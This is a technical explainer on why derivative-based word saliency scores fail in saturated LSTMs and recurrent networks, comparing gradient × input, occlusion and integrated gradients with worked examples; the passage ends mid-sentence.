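# Why derivative-based word saliency fails in saturated recurrent networks, and what measures without derivatives do instead

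## How words are scored in a recurrent network

Word saliency methods explain a single output of a neural network that processes text by scoring how much each word contributed to that output. The network's developer usually uses these scores, for example to check whether a film review was classified as negative because of the word "dreadful" or because of the director's name. One common method differentiates the network's output with respect to each word. It takes little computation and works on any differentiable network. But in recurrent networks, which process a text one word at a time, the derivative can be close to zero even for the word that decided the output.

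### From words to a score

A network does arithmetic on continuous numbers, but text consists of discrete tokens. Sun, Yang and colleagues (2021) give this as the reason methods for explaining image classifiers do not carry over directly to language, in *Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing*. Every word in the network's vocabulary has a *word vector*, a list of numbers that training usually adjusts along with the network's other parameters, and the network starts by looking up the vector for each word in the text. The sentiment classifiers in *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2015) used 60 numbers per word. In this section, $x_t$ is the vector of the word at position $t$ in a sentence of $T$ words.

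A recurrent network keeps a second vector, the hidden state $h_t$, as a running summary of what it has read so far. In the simplest version each new word updates the summary by

$$h_t = \tanh(W x_t + V h_{t-1} + b)$$

where the matrices $W$ and $V$ and the bias vector $b$ are the same at every position, and tanh squashes each number into the range from −1 to 1. After the last word, a linear layer turns $h_T$ into one number per class, the *logit*, and a further function (softmax) turns the logits into probabilities. Below, $s$ is the logit of whichever class needs explaining.

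Most of the work on word saliency in recurrent networks concerns a more elaborate design, the long short-term memory network or LSTM, which Hochreiter and Schmidhuber introduced in 1997. It adds a *cell*, $c_t$, which carries information along the sentence. Arras, Montavon and colleagues (2017), in *Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis*, and Murdoch and Szlam (2017), in *Automatic Rule Extraction from Long Short Term Memory Networks*, use essentially the same equations:

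$$i_t = \sigma(W_i x_t + V_i h_{t-1} + b_i)$$
$$f_t = \sigma(W_f x_t + V_f h_{t-1} + b_f)$$
$$o_t = \sigma(W_o x_t + V_o h_{t-1} + b_o)$$
$$g_t = \tanh(W_g x_t + V_g h_{t-1} + b_g)$$
$$c_t = i_t \odot g_t + f_t \odot c_{t-1}$$
$$h_t = o_t \odot \tanh(c_t)$$
$$s = u \cdot h_T + b_s$$

Here $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the sigmoid, which maps its input to a value between 0 and 1, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The vector $u$ and the number $b_s$ belong to the final linear layer. Both $h_0$ and $c_0$ are zero.

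The vectors $i_t$, $f_t$ and $o_t$ are *gates*. *A Critical Review of Recurrent Neural Networks for Sequence Learning* (2015) attributes the name to the way a gate's value multiplies another signal. A value of one lets the whole signal through, and a value of zero blocks it. The *candidate* $g_t$ is what the network may write into the cell when it reads word $t$. The input gate $i_t$ sets how much of the candidate is added, the forget gate $f_t$ sets how much of the old cell is kept, and the output gate $o_t$ sets how much of the cell reaches the hidden state. Suppose one entry of the cell holds 0.5, and the next word produces a candidate of −1 with the input gate at 0.8 and the forget gate at 0.9. The new cell value is 0.8 × (−1) + 0.9 × 0.5 = −0.35. If the output gate is 0.5, the matching entry of the hidden state is 0.5 × tanh(−0.35), or about −0.17.

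Some LSTMs differ from the version above. The original had no forget gate. According to *Optimizing and Contrasting Recurrent Neural Network Architectures* (2015), the cell kept its previous value with a fixed weight of 1 until Gers and colleagues replaced that weight with a gate in 2000. The equations in *LSTM: A Search Space Odyssey* (2015) also include direct connections from the cell to the gates.

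Applying the cell equation over and over gives a formula on which Murdoch and Szlam build their own word scores:

$$c_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} (f_{t+1} \odot \dots \odot f_T) \odot i_t \odot g_t$$

The final cell state is a sum with one term per word, and every forget gate after a word shrinks that word's term. These terms don't fully separate the words' contributions, because $i_t$ and $g_t$ depend on $h_{t-1}$, and therefore on all the earlier words, and the later forget gates depend on word $t$.

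### Two scores from one derivative

Derivative saliency came to language from vision. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) proposed it for image classifiers in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, and credited Baehrens and colleagues with a similar technique in Bayesian classification. They reasoned that when a score is a weighted sum of pixels, the size of a pixel's weight is a natural measure of its importance. A deep network is not linear, but near any given image a first-order Taylor expansion approximates it by a linear function whose weights are the derivatives of the class score. They therefore scored each pixel by the absolute value of its derivative, using the largest absolute value where a pixel has several colour channels. This requires a single backward pass through the network.

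A word has a whole vector where a grey pixel has one number, so its derivative is a vector as well. *Derivative saliency* reduces it to its length:

$$\left\lVert \frac{\partial s}{\partial x_t} \right\rVert$$

The calculation varies slightly between papers. Li and colleagues plotted the absolute value of each entry in the gradient as a heat map and did not compute a total for each word. Arras and colleagues summed the squares of the entries, which gives the squared length of the gradient. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (Bastings and Filippova, 2020) uses the length itself, which ranks the words in a sentence in the same order. None of these scores can be negative, so they can't distinguish a word that supports the class from one that counts against it.

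*Gradient × input* takes the same derivative and multiplies it into the word's own vector, as a dot product:

$$x_t \cdot \frac{\partial s}{\partial x_t}$$

This score, which has a sign, first appeared for text almost by accident. Denil, Demiraj and colleagues (2014), in *Modelling, Visualising and Summarising Documents with a Single Convolutional Neural Network*, applied the method of Simonyan and colleagues to film reviews and scored each word by the magnitude of a derivative. Later that year, Denil, Demiraj and de Freitas (2014), in *Extraction of Salient Sentences from Labelled Documents*, explained how to differentiate with respect to a word, which is not a number. Looking up a word's vector is the same as multiplying the table of all word vectors by an indicator, a list with a 1 at the word's place in the dictionary and zeros elsewhere. By the chain rule, the derivative with respect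 to that 1 is the dot product of the word's vector and the derivative with respect to that vector. This is gradient × input, except that they differentiated the training loss for the label opposite to the network's prediction, where later authors differentiate the class score, and they discarded the sign at the end.

Both of these papers used convolutional networks, which slide filters over the text and have no recurrent state. Li and colleagues applied derivative saliency to simple recurrent networks and LSTMs, and warned that first derivatives may be only a rough approximation in highly non-linear cases.

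Researchers disagree about whom to credit for gradient × input. Bastings and Filippova credit Denil and colleagues. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) and *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) credit a 2016 paper by Shrikumar and colleagues, who were aiming for a sharper map. Murdoch and Szlam list Denil and colleagues among those who used the length of the derivative, but that does not match the formula in the second 2014 paper. Denil and colleagues have the better claim based on the dates, at least for text.

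A linear recurrent network small enough to work out by hand shows how much the two scores can differ. It has one hidden unit and no squashing function, so $h_t = 0.5\,h_{t-1} + w \cdot x_t$, with $w = (3, 4)$, and the logit for "positive" is $s = h_2$. The text is "dreadful film", with word vectors (−2, −1) for "dreadful" and (1, −0.5) for "film". The hidden state is −10 after "dreadful" and −5 + 1 = −4 after "film", so the network classifies the text as negative.

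| Word | Derivative of the logit | Derivative saliency | Gradient × input |
|---|---|---|---|
| dreadful | (1.5, 2) | 2.5 | −5 |
| film | (3, 4) | 5 | +1 |

Derivative saliency scores "film" twice as high as "dreadful". It would score the second word twice as high as the first for any pair of words, because the derivative of a linear function does not depend on the input. The first word scores 2.5 whether it is "dreadful", "superb" or "the". The score reflects only the word's position and the factor of 0.5 by which the network discounts older words. Gradient × input gives "dreadful" −5 and "film" +1, which add up to the logit of −4. Replacing the vector for "dreadful" with zeros raises the logit from −4 to +1, which confirms the word's score of −5.

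### Sensitivity and contribution

The derivatives in the table are correct. They measure *sensitivity*, which is how much the logit would change if the word's vector changed slightly. The −5 for "dreadful" measures *contribution*, which is how much of the logit the word accounts for. People who ask which words drove an output nearly always want the contribution.

Ancona and colleagues illustrate the difference with two investments, whose combined value after ten years is 1.05 times the first plus 10 times the second. An extra dollar should go into the second, whose derivative is nearly ten times as large. But if the investor had put 100,000 dollars into the first and 1,000 into the second, 105,000 of the final 115,000 dollars would have come from the first and only 10,000 from the second (the paper gives this last figure as 1,000, which is inconsistent with its total). The first investment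 would therefore have contributed more, even though the second has the larger derivative in the same model.

*Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017) makes the same point by considering what the scores add up to. Squared derivatives sum to the squared length of the gradient, so they divide the function's local *variation* among the inputs but do not explain its value. The terms for this distinction are inconsistent. Ancona and colleagues call the two kinds of score local and global. Bastings and Filippova contrast sensitivity with "saliency", by which they mean contribution, but the saliency maps of Simonyan and colleagues measure sensitivity.

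Sensitivity is the right quantity for building adversarial examples, which are inputs altered as little as possible to change the output. Even this use is awkward for text, since a small step away from a word's vector usually leads to a point that doesn't correspond to any word.

In the linear example, multiplying the derivative by the input converted sensitivity into contribution. Ancona and colleagues prove that for linear models gradient × input agrees with every other method they compare, including deletion. The agreement breaks when a curve flattens, and *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) uses such a curve to argue against plain derivatives. Let $f(x)$ rise in a straight line from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$, and stay at 1 from there on. At an input of $x = 2$, the derivative is zero. This is correct as a measure of sensitivity, since moving $x$ to 1.9 or 2.1 doesn't change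 the output, but wrong as a measure of contribution. The output is 1, it would be 0 if $x$ were 0, and there is no other input that could account for the difference. Gradient × input is also zero here (2 × 0), because the derivative is its only information about the network.

A contribution score compares the input with an alternative. The output of 1 can be attributed to $x$ only if the alternative is $x = 0$. If the alternative were $x = 1.5$, the contribution would be zero, and the derivative would be correct. Any contribution score therefore needs some definition of a word's absence, whether explicit or implicit, whereas sensitivity needs only the input itself. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* sets a requirement that plain derivatives fail: if an input and a reference input differ in one feature, and the network's outputs for them differ, that feature must get a nonzero score.

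The curve has a corner at 1, so it has no derivative there. The sigmoid and tanh functions in an LSTM have derivatives everywhere, but those derivatives become very small when the functions saturate.

### Three families of measure, and two different claims

Methods for scoring words fall into three broad families. Derivative measures, such as derivative saliency and gradient × input, use the slope of the output at one or more inputs. Finite-change measures replace a word's vector with zeros (*occlusion*) or delete the word from the sentence (*omission*), then record how much the output changes. *Decompositions* split the output of a single pass into one share per word. Examples are layer-wise relevance propagation, which Arras and colleagues extended to LSTMs, and the contextual decomposition from *Beyond Word Importance* (2018).

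Papers that depart from the derivative can be making either of two claims: that the measure works without derivatives, or that it is *perturbation-free*, meaning that it rests on no change to the input, finite or infinitesimal. These are easy to run together, but a derivative is itself the limit of a perturbation. Shrink the vector of word $t$ by a small fraction $\varepsilon$, leave the other words alone, and divide the resulting drop in the logit by $\varepsilon$. As $\varepsilon$ goes to zero, the result is gradient × input:

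$$x_t \cdot \frac{\partial s}{\partial x_t} = \lim_{\varepsilon \to 0} \frac{s(x_t) - s((1-\varepsilon)\,x_t)}{\varepsilon}$$

If we set $\varepsilon = 1$ and drop the limit, the right side becomes the logit with the word minus the logit with zeros in its place. This is occlusion, so the two scores differ only in step size.

Ancona and colleagues show that the occlusion score of a feature equals the feature's value times the *average* derivative as the feature goes from zero to that value. On the curve that goes flat, the derivative is 1 from 0 to 1 and 0 from 1 to 2, so the average is 0.5. Multiplying that by the feature's value of 2 gives 1, the whole output. Occlusion computes this score with two forward passes and no derivatives, but one of those passes runs the network on a perturbed input that nobody wrote.

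To calculate a derivative, the computer runs the network once on the real sentence and applies the chain rule backwards, without perturbing the input. But the result still describes a rate of change under an imagined small step. A perturbation-free measure can't rely on even an imagined change, so being perturbation-free is a stricter condition than being derivative-free. Occlusion, for example, avoids derivatives but still changes the input. If it finds a decisive word that the derivative missed, that supports taking a larger step, but it doesn't show that perturbing the input was the mistake.

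## Saturation: why a decisive word can have a near-zero derivative

An infinitesimal step and a full-sized step give different scores wherever the curve between them bends. The two squashing functions in an LSTM bend a great deal, and their derivatives show how quickly they flatten:

$$\tanh'(z) = 1 - \tanh^2(z) \qquad\qquad \sigma'(z) = \sigma(z)\,(1 - \sigma(z))$$

| $z$ | $\tanh(z)$ | Slope of tanh | $\sigma(z)$ | Slope of sigmoid |
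|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.762 | 0.420 | 0.731 | 0.197 |
| 2 | 0.964 | 0.071 | 0.881 | 0.105 |
| 4 | 0.9993 | 0.0013 | 0.982 | 0.018 |
| 6 | 0.99999 | 0.00002 | 0.998 | 0.0025 |

Each curve has the same slope at $-z$ as at $z$. Between 0 and 4, the slope of tanh falls by a factor of about 750 and the slope of the sigmoid by about 14. The sigmoid flattens later because it is a tanh curve stretched to twice the width. On the flat part, each further unit of $z$ divides the slope of tanh by about 7.4 and the slope of the sigmoid by about 2.7. A unit *saturates* when its input falls on this flat part of the curve.

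### A weak word scored fifty times above a strong one

Suppose a unit computes the candidate $\tanh(ux)$, where $x$ is 1 if a certain word is present and 0 if not, and $u$ is how strongly the word drives the unit. At $x = 1$, gradient × input is $u(1 - \tanh^2 u)$. Removing the word sets $x$ to 0 and changes the candidate by $\tanh(u)$.

| $u$ | Gradient × input | Change when the word is removed |
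|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| 0.77 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.96 |
| 4 | 0.005 | 0.999 |
| 8 | 0.000004 | 1.000 |

The two scores nearly agree for a weak word. As $u$ increases, gradient × input peaks at about $u = 0.77$ and then falls, while the word's actual effect keeps growing towards 1.

A text can contain both kinds of word, as in "watchable, superb", with $u = 0.3$ for "watchable" and $u = 4$ for "superb". If the gates are held open so that the cell adds the two candidates, and the output is read straight from the cell, the output is 0.29 + 1.00 = 1.29. Neither word affects the other's candidate, so "superb" supplied more than three quarters of the total. But gradient × input gives "superb" 0.005 and "watchable" 0.27, scoring the weaker word about fifty times higher than the stronger one.

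Derivative saliency does even worse. In a network where all words share the weight vector $W_g$, the derivative with respect to a word's vector is $W_g$ times the slope. The lengths of the two derivatives therefore have the same ratio as the slopes, 0.915 to 0.0013, or nearly 700 to 1. Multiplying by the input recovers the factor $u$, but $u$ grows linearly while the slope shrinks exponentially. In *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) likewise conclude that gradient × input uses the input's sign and strength but does not solve saturation. In *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs*, Hao (2020) set the weights of an LSTM by hand with an adjustable $u$ of this kind, and gradient × input came out as zero for every symbol at $u = 8$.

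### Where an LSTM can saturate

A real LSTM has more places to saturate than the candidate. For a network with one hidden unit, differentiating the LSTM equations with respect to the current word gives

$$\frac{\partial c_t}{\partial x_t} = i_t(1-g_t^2)\,W_g + g_t\, i_t(1-i_t)\,W_i + c_{t-1}\, f_t(1-f_t)\,W_f$$

$$\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial x_t} = o_t\,(1-\tanh^2 c_t)\,\frac{\partial c_t}{\partial x_t} + \tanh(c_t)\, o_t(1-o_t)\,W_o$$

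Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2019), in *Input-Cell Attention Reduces Vanishing Saliency of Recurrent Neural Networks*, write out the matching derivative with respect to the previous hidden state, which contains the same slopes. (Their printed formula multiplies the candidate's slope by the candidate itself, where the product rule gives the input gate.)

The factor $1 - g_t^2$, the slope of the candidate, is smallest for words that write close to the maximum amount into the cell, as "superb" did above.

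The factors $i_t(1-i_t)$, $f_t(1-f_t)$ and $o_t(1-o_t)$ are the slopes of the gates. They matter for words that act by setting a gate and add nothing to the cell themselves, such as a "but" that clears away what came before. Suppose the cell holds −0.9 after a string of complaints, and "but" changes the forget gate's input from 3 to −6. The gate falls from 0.953 to 0.0025, so the value kept in the cell changes from −0.857 to −0.002, a rise of 0.855. Yet the gradient × input for "but" is only −0.9 × 0.0025 × (−9), or 0.02, because the gate's slope at −6 is about 0.0025. The derivative is also near zero for a word that preserves an old memory by pushing the gate close to 1.

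When a gate is closed, a small derivative can also be accurate. If earlier words have shut the input gate, almost none of the current word's candidate enters the cell. The factor $i_t$ makes the candidate's term in the derivative tiny, and the word did contribute little through that route. The error is in the score of whichever earlier word shut the gate.

Finally, $1 - \tanh^2 c_t$ is the slope of the tanh through which the network reads the cell. Each candidate lies between −1 and 1, but the cell adds up many of them. If ten words each add 0.5 to a cell with an open forget gate, they bring it from 0 to 5, where the slope is about 0.0002. At the last word, this factor shrinks the derivative for every word that contributed to that entry of the cell, and it can do so however recent the word is. *Fast Saturating Gate for Learning Long Time Scales with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2022) treats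 decay over time steps, which does depend on how recent a word is, as a separate cause of vanishing derivatives.

Trained networks work partly in these ranges. In *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2015) trained LSTMs to predict the next character in *War and Peace* or the Linux source code, and counted how often each gate was below 0.1 or above 0.9. In the upper two layers of a three-layer network, many gates were at one extreme or the other most of the time, and several forget gates were almost always above 0.9. Gates in the first layer mostly stayed in between, which the researchers struggled to explain. *Visualisation and 'diagnostic classifiers' reveal how recurrent and recursive neural networks process* (2017) repeats the count on a gated recurrent unit (GRU), which is similar to an LSTM but simpler, and also finds cells that keep their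 previous value much of the time.

These thresholds are loose. At 0.9 a gate's slope is still 0.09, more than a third of the maximum, so we can't tell from the counts how many gates have a derivative near zero. The counts also leave out the candidates and the tanh of the cell. *Improving the Gating Mechanism of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Gu, Gulcehre and colleagues, 2019) gives a separate reason to expect some gates with very small slopes. If a forget gate stays at $f$, an input's contribution shrinks to $f^k$ of its size after $k$ steps, so the memory lasts about $1/(1-f)$ steps. Holding a word for 100 steps therefore requires a gate of about 0.99, whose slope is 0.0099, about 25 times smaller than the maximum. Gu and colleagues studied how such small slopes stop a gate from learning during training, but the same slopes also enter a word's score.

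### When every word shrinks by the same factor

A word's saliency score should reflect how different the output would be without the word. In trained networks, the units that respond to decisive words often operate on the flat part of their activation curves, where the derivative is close to zero however much the word contributed. Derivative saliency can therefore rank decisive words below minor ones.

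The claim about what a score should reflect is a choice about what to measure, and someone who wants to measure sensitivity can reject it. The claim about the flat part follows from calculus. The claim about how often units operate there is empirical, and the gate counts are suggestive evidence for it. Even if all three claims are true, the conclusion doesn't follow, because a near-zero derivative produces a wrong ranking only if saturation shrinks some words' derivatives more than others.

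Consider a network that adds up its words' contributions and applies a single tanh to the sum. One word adds 3 and another adds 1, so the output is $\tanh(4) = 0.9993$. The gradient × input scores are 3 × 0.00134 = 0.0040 and 1 × 0.00134 = 0.0013, which together account for about half a percent of the output. Dividing each score by their sum, as one would to colour a heat map, gives 75% and 25%, the same shares the words have in the sum before the tanh. Saturation shrinks both scores by the same factor here, so it doesn't change their ranking.

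This objection refutes the simplest version of the argument, that the derivative fails whenever the output is flat. But the common factor differs from text to text, so a word's score in one review can't be compared with its score in another. And if the factor is exactly zero, nothing remains to normalise. Shrikumar and colleagues give a small network whose output rises with the sum of two inputs until the sum reaches 1, then stays at 1. When both inputs are 1, both derivatives are zero. Setting only one input to zero still leaves the output at 1, so deleting them one at a time doesn't help either.

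More importantly, the factor is common to all the words only when they pass through the same flat unit and no other. In "watchable, superb", each word has its own candidate, with its own slope. The gates also take a new value at every word. Even the tanh of the cell breaks the condition once there are several units. Suppose the output is $\tanh(c_1) + \tanh(c_2)$, where "superb" adds 4 to the first cell and "watchable" adds 0.3 to the second. The scores are again 0.005 and 0.27, even though the candidates are not squashed. An LSTM classifier typically has dozens or hundreds of cells, and the final tanh leaves the ranking unchanged only if all the words spread their influence over those cells in the same proportions.

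### The softmax is a special case

The softmax also flattens, since a probability of 0.999 has little room to rise. It sits outside the recurrent network, and its effect can be worked out exactly. Write $p_c$ for the probability of class $c$ and $s_c$ for its logit. The derivative that Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, work out can be regrouped as

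$$\frac{\partial p_c}{\partial x_t} = p_c(1-p_c)\left(\frac{\partial s_c}{\partial x_t} - \sum_{k \neq c} \frac{p_k}{1-p_c}\,\frac{\partial s_k}{\partial x_t}\right)$$

The expression in the large brackets is the slope of the class's lead over a weighted average of its rivals. The factor in front is 0.25 at a probability of 0.5 and 0.001 at 0.999, and it is the same for every word in the text. Softmax saturation therefore acts only as a common factor, which shrinks the scores for a confident prediction but can't reorder them. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) similarly proves that, for one kind of image heat map, the map for a probability is a weighted sum of differences between the maps for the logits.

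Differentiating the logit instead of the probability removes the factor $p_c(1-p_c)$. This is enough if the softmax is the only part that saturates between the words and the output, as in a linear classifier followed by a softmax. It does not help with saturated candidates, gates or cells, because they come before the logit. In *Gradients of Counterfactuals*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2016) tested for saturation in Inception, an image classifier, by dimming thirty images towards black and tracking the score of the top class. As the images approached full brightness, the probability, the logit and the activity of the intermediate layers all levelled off.

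Lerma and Lucas also suggest differentiating the logarithm of the probability. This derivative keeps the factor $1-p_c$, so it still vanishes when the network is confident in class $c$. In their preliminary tests on images, the results rarely looked different from those for the plain probability. Denil and colleagues avoided this problem because they differentiated the loss for the label opposite to the prediction. That label has a probability near 0, so their factor is near 1.

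Saturation in a final softmax or sigmoid can also distort the scores of methods that avoid derivatives. Shrikumar and colleagues consider a sigmoid whose logit is the sum of two inputs, and split the output's rise from 0.5 to 1 between them. Inputs of 50 and 0 get scores of 0.5 and 0, while inputs of 100 and 100 get 0.25 each, so the first input's score halves even though its value doubles. They therefore compute scores for the logit instead of the sigmoid's output.

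Derivatives of the logit can also mislead. Adding the same quantity to every class's logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, but if that quantity depends on the input, it changes the logits' derivatives. *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) points out that anyone can therefore alter these derivatives arbitrarily without affecting the loss. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates such an attack on an image classifier, badly distorting the heat maps for the logits without changing the classifier's outputs. In text, a word that raises every logit equally would get a high score for the predicted class despite having no influence on the decision. Subtracting each word's average score over all the classes, as Shrikumar and colleagues do, cancels any such shared part.

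*Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement* (Poerner, Roth and Schütze, 2018) found little difference between the logit and the probability in a test on text. The test shuffled sentences from different documents, joined them ten at a time, and had a network classify the result. A method scored a hit if its top-ranked word came from a document of the predicted class. On newsgroup posts with 20 topics, gradient × input had a hit rate of 0.79 for the logit and 0.78 for the probability in a GRU, and 0.59 for both in an LSTM. On Yelp reviews with two classes, the probability did slightly better, with 0.92 against 0.88 in the GRU and 0.84 against 0.81 in the LSTM. The formula would lead us to expect these results, because the common factor does not change the ranking, and the probability includes evidence against the rival class, which the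 logit alone leaves out.

### The Penn Treebank study

The most direct evidence of saturation in an LSTM on real text also comes from Sundararajan and colleagues. They tested an LSTM that predicts the next word in the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text, on 20 random passages from the test data. For each passage, they multiplied the vectors of the first ten words by a number $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 and plotted the probability of the next word against $\alpha$. All but one of the curves started near zero, varied in the middle, and flattened near $\alpha = 1$, where the words have their real vectors. The exception was a passage whose next word was outside the vocabulary.

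A flat curve is weaker evidence than it looks. By the chain rule, its slope at $\alpha = 1$ is the *sum* of gradient × input over the ten words:

$$\left.\frac{dp}{d\alpha}\right|_{\alpha=1} = \sum_{t} x_t \cdot \frac{\partial p}{\partial x_t}$$

The sum can be near zero because every term is small or because large positive and negative terms cancel. The argument also depends on the terms shrinking unequally, which a flat curve does not show.

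The paper examines individual words in two sentences. In the first, after reading "the shareholders claimed more", the network assigns "than" a probability of 0.5307. The table compares the derivative with integrated gradients, which sum derivatives along a path from a baseline to the real vectors.

| Word | Derivative | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|
| the | 0.0007 | −0.1814 |
| shareholders | −0.0021 | −0.1363 |
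| claimed | 0.0054 | 0.1890 |
| more | −0.0009 | 0.6609 |

"More" is the obvious reason to expect "than", but the derivative gives it a slightly negative score. This near-zero derivative must come from inside the LSTM, because the softmax isn't saturated. At a probability of 0.53, the factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.249, close to its maximum of 0.25.

Dividing 0.6609 by 0.0009 shows that the derivative understates "more" by a factor of about 700 only if the two columns have the same units. The integrated gradients are shares of a probability, and they add up to 0.5322, close to the prediction. The paper doesn't explain how it turned each word's derivative, which is a vector, into one number. The number can't be the vector's length, since some of the values are negative. If the paper used gradient × input, the units match. If it added up the raw entries of the derivative, the values are probabilities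 per unit of word vector, and their size can't be compared with that of the integrated gradients.

The ranking within each column doesn't depend on this. By size, "more" ranks first of four words under integrated gradients but third under the derivative, behind "claimed" and "shareholders". A common factor couldn't change the order, so the sentence shows the unequal effect that the argument depends on, provided the integrated gradients are right about "more". The paper cites English usage to support them but doesn't test them by removing the word.

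The other sentence is a milder case. The network has to predict the second "ual", a company name that has already occurred once. Integrated gradients score the first "ual" well above every other word, at 0.0042 compared with 0.0020 for "after". The derivatives of "after", "news" and "ual" are all similar, between 0.00005 and 0.00007. The network gave the right word a probability of only 0.0062, so the softmax partly explains why the derivatives are small, but not their order. These two sentences show that the failure happens in a trained LSTM, but they are little evidence of how often it happens, and the researchers don't indicate how they chose them.

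Other results suggest that saturation is far from universal. When Li and colleagues plotted derivatives for "I hate the movie", a simple recurrent network, an LSTM and a bidirectional LSTM all gave "hate", surely the decisive word, a high saliency, and the LSTM did so more clearly than the simple network. In a longer sentence, "hate" still stood out seven or eight words later. On handwritten digits, Shrikumar and colleagues found that integrated gradients did about as well as gradient × input and inferred that saturation is uncommon there, though their network was convolutional, not recurrent.

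A result from Poerner and colleagues is harder to reconcile with the saturation argument, because it concerns an LSTM on which the derivative clearly failed. They had assumed that the LSTM's poor hit rate of 0.59 on newsgroup posts was due to large cell values saturating the final tanh. Integrated gradients should then have raised the rate substantially, but they raised it only to 0.60 for the logit and 0.62 for the probability, while layer-wise relevance propagation reached 0.79. On a small set of posts in which people had marked the relevant words, integrated gradients gained more, from 0.20 to 0.40 for the probability, but relevance propagation reached 0.74. Poerner and colleagues suggest that their 50 steps along the path may have been too few. If 50 steps were enough, something other than saturation at the real input caused most of the derivative's failure on this LSTM.

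## Vanishing derivatives over time: why early words fade

Saturation distorts the ranking of words only when it shrinks some derivatives more than others. In a recurrent network, a word's position alone causes this difference. In a 200-word review, the derivative for the last word passes through one update of the hidden state, while the derivative for the first word passes through 200, and each update multiplies it by another factor. If most of these factors are below 1, early words score lower than late ones regardless of their meaning.

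### One factor for every later word

For the simple recurrent network, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial s}{\partial x_t} = u^\top J_T\, J_{T-1} \cdots J_{t+1}\, D_t W, \qquad J_k = D_k V$$

where $D_k$ is a diagonal matrix of the tanh slopes at step $k$, which are $1-h_k^2$. Each $J_k$ is a *Jacobian*, a table of the derivatives of every entry of $h_k$ with respect to every entry of $h_{k-1}$. A word with 30 words after it has 30 Jacobians in its derivative. With a single unit, a recurrent weight of 0.9 and a hidden state that stays at 0.5, each factor is 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.675, and ten steps leave 2% of the derivative.

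Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio (2012), in *On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks*, worked out when such a product must vanish, because in training it determines whether a network can learn from early inputs. They state that the product shrinks exponentially with the number of steps if the largest eigenvalue of $V$ is smaller in size than $1/\gamma$, where $\gamma$ is the steepest slope of the squashing function (1 for tanh, 1/4 for the sigmoid). Their proof needs a slightly stronger condition, because it bounds the norm of $V$, which can exceed the largest eigenvalue. With larger recurrent weights, the product can vanish or explode, depending on the slopes.

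When the norm of $V$ is below 1 in a tanh network, a vanishing derivative correctly indicates that the early word has almost no effect. The bound on the derivative holds at every possible hidden state, including those the real sentence never produces. Suppose the norm is 0.8 and two versions of a text differ only in an early word. Each later word shrinks the difference between their hidden states to at most 0.8 of its previous size, so after 30 words at most about 0.1% remains. Even replacing the early word therefore has almost no effect. Pascanu and colleagues make a similar point about training penalties that keep the recurrent weights this small, under which any information that enters the network dies out exponentially.

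### Remembering without a derivative

With larger recurrent weights, a network can remember a word even as the derivative with respect to that word vanishes. For example, suppose a network has one unit with $h_t = \tanh(v\,h_{t-1} + x_t)$ and reads its output directly from the last hidden state. The first word is "superb", with $x_1 = 1$, and ten neutral words follow, each with $x_t = 0$.

| Recurrent weight $v$ | Final state | Gradient × input for "superb" | Change when its vector is set to zero |
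|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.0007 | 0.0003 | 0.0007 |
| 2 | 0.9575 | 0.00000002 | 0.9575 |

With a weight of 0.5, "superb" has almost no effect on the final state, and both scores are close to zero. With a weight of 2, the word determines the entire output. If the first word had been "dreadful", with $x_1 = -1$, the final state would have been −0.9575. Yet the derivative for "superb" is more than ten thousand times smaller than with a weight of 0.5.

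The values 0.9575 and −0.9575 are *attractors*, states that the network moves towards and then stays in. According to Pascanu and colleagues, when the product vanishes, the state is close to an attractor that the network would have reached from any state near the earlier one. The derivative only covers small changes, such as replacing "superb" with a slightly weaker word, which leads to the same attractor, and not larger ones, such as replacing it with "dreadful", which leads to the other attractor.

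Reliable memory makes this situation likely. A unit of this kind has to pull disturbed states back to where they were to hold a fact for many steps despite small disturbances, and pulling nearby states together makes the derivative small. *Hierarchical Recurrent Neural Networks for Long-term Dependencies* cites a 1994 analysis by Bengio, Simard and Frasconi that traces the difficulty of learning long dependencies to this matrix product and also connects it with storing information reliably.

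### The path through the cell

An LSTM passes two vectors from one step to the next, the cell and the hidden state, so its Jacobian has to cover both. Kanuparthi, Arpit and colleagues (2018), in *h-detach*, derived the recursion for the derivative with respect to a weight. After the word's own step, the same matrices carry its derivative forward:

$$\begin{pmatrix} dc_k \\ dh_k \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} F_k & \Psi_k \\ \Delta_k F_k & \Omega_k + \Delta_k \Psi_k \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} dc_{k-1} \\ dh_{k-1} \end{pmatrix}$$

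Here $F_k$ is the diagonal matrix of forget gates, and $\Delta_k$ is the diagonal matrix of $o_k \odot (1-\tanh^2 c_k)$, the output gate times the slope of the tanh applied to the cell. The matrix $\Psi_k$ holds the previous hidden state's effect on the cell through the input gate, the forget gate and the candidate, and $\Omega_k$ holds its effect through the output gate. Both contain recurrent weights multiplied by slopes.

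The top left entry, from cell to cell, is the forget gate alone. The output gate and the tanh slope appear only in the bottom row, where the signal leaves the cell for the hidden state. A signal that stays in the cell until the last word therefore meets them once:

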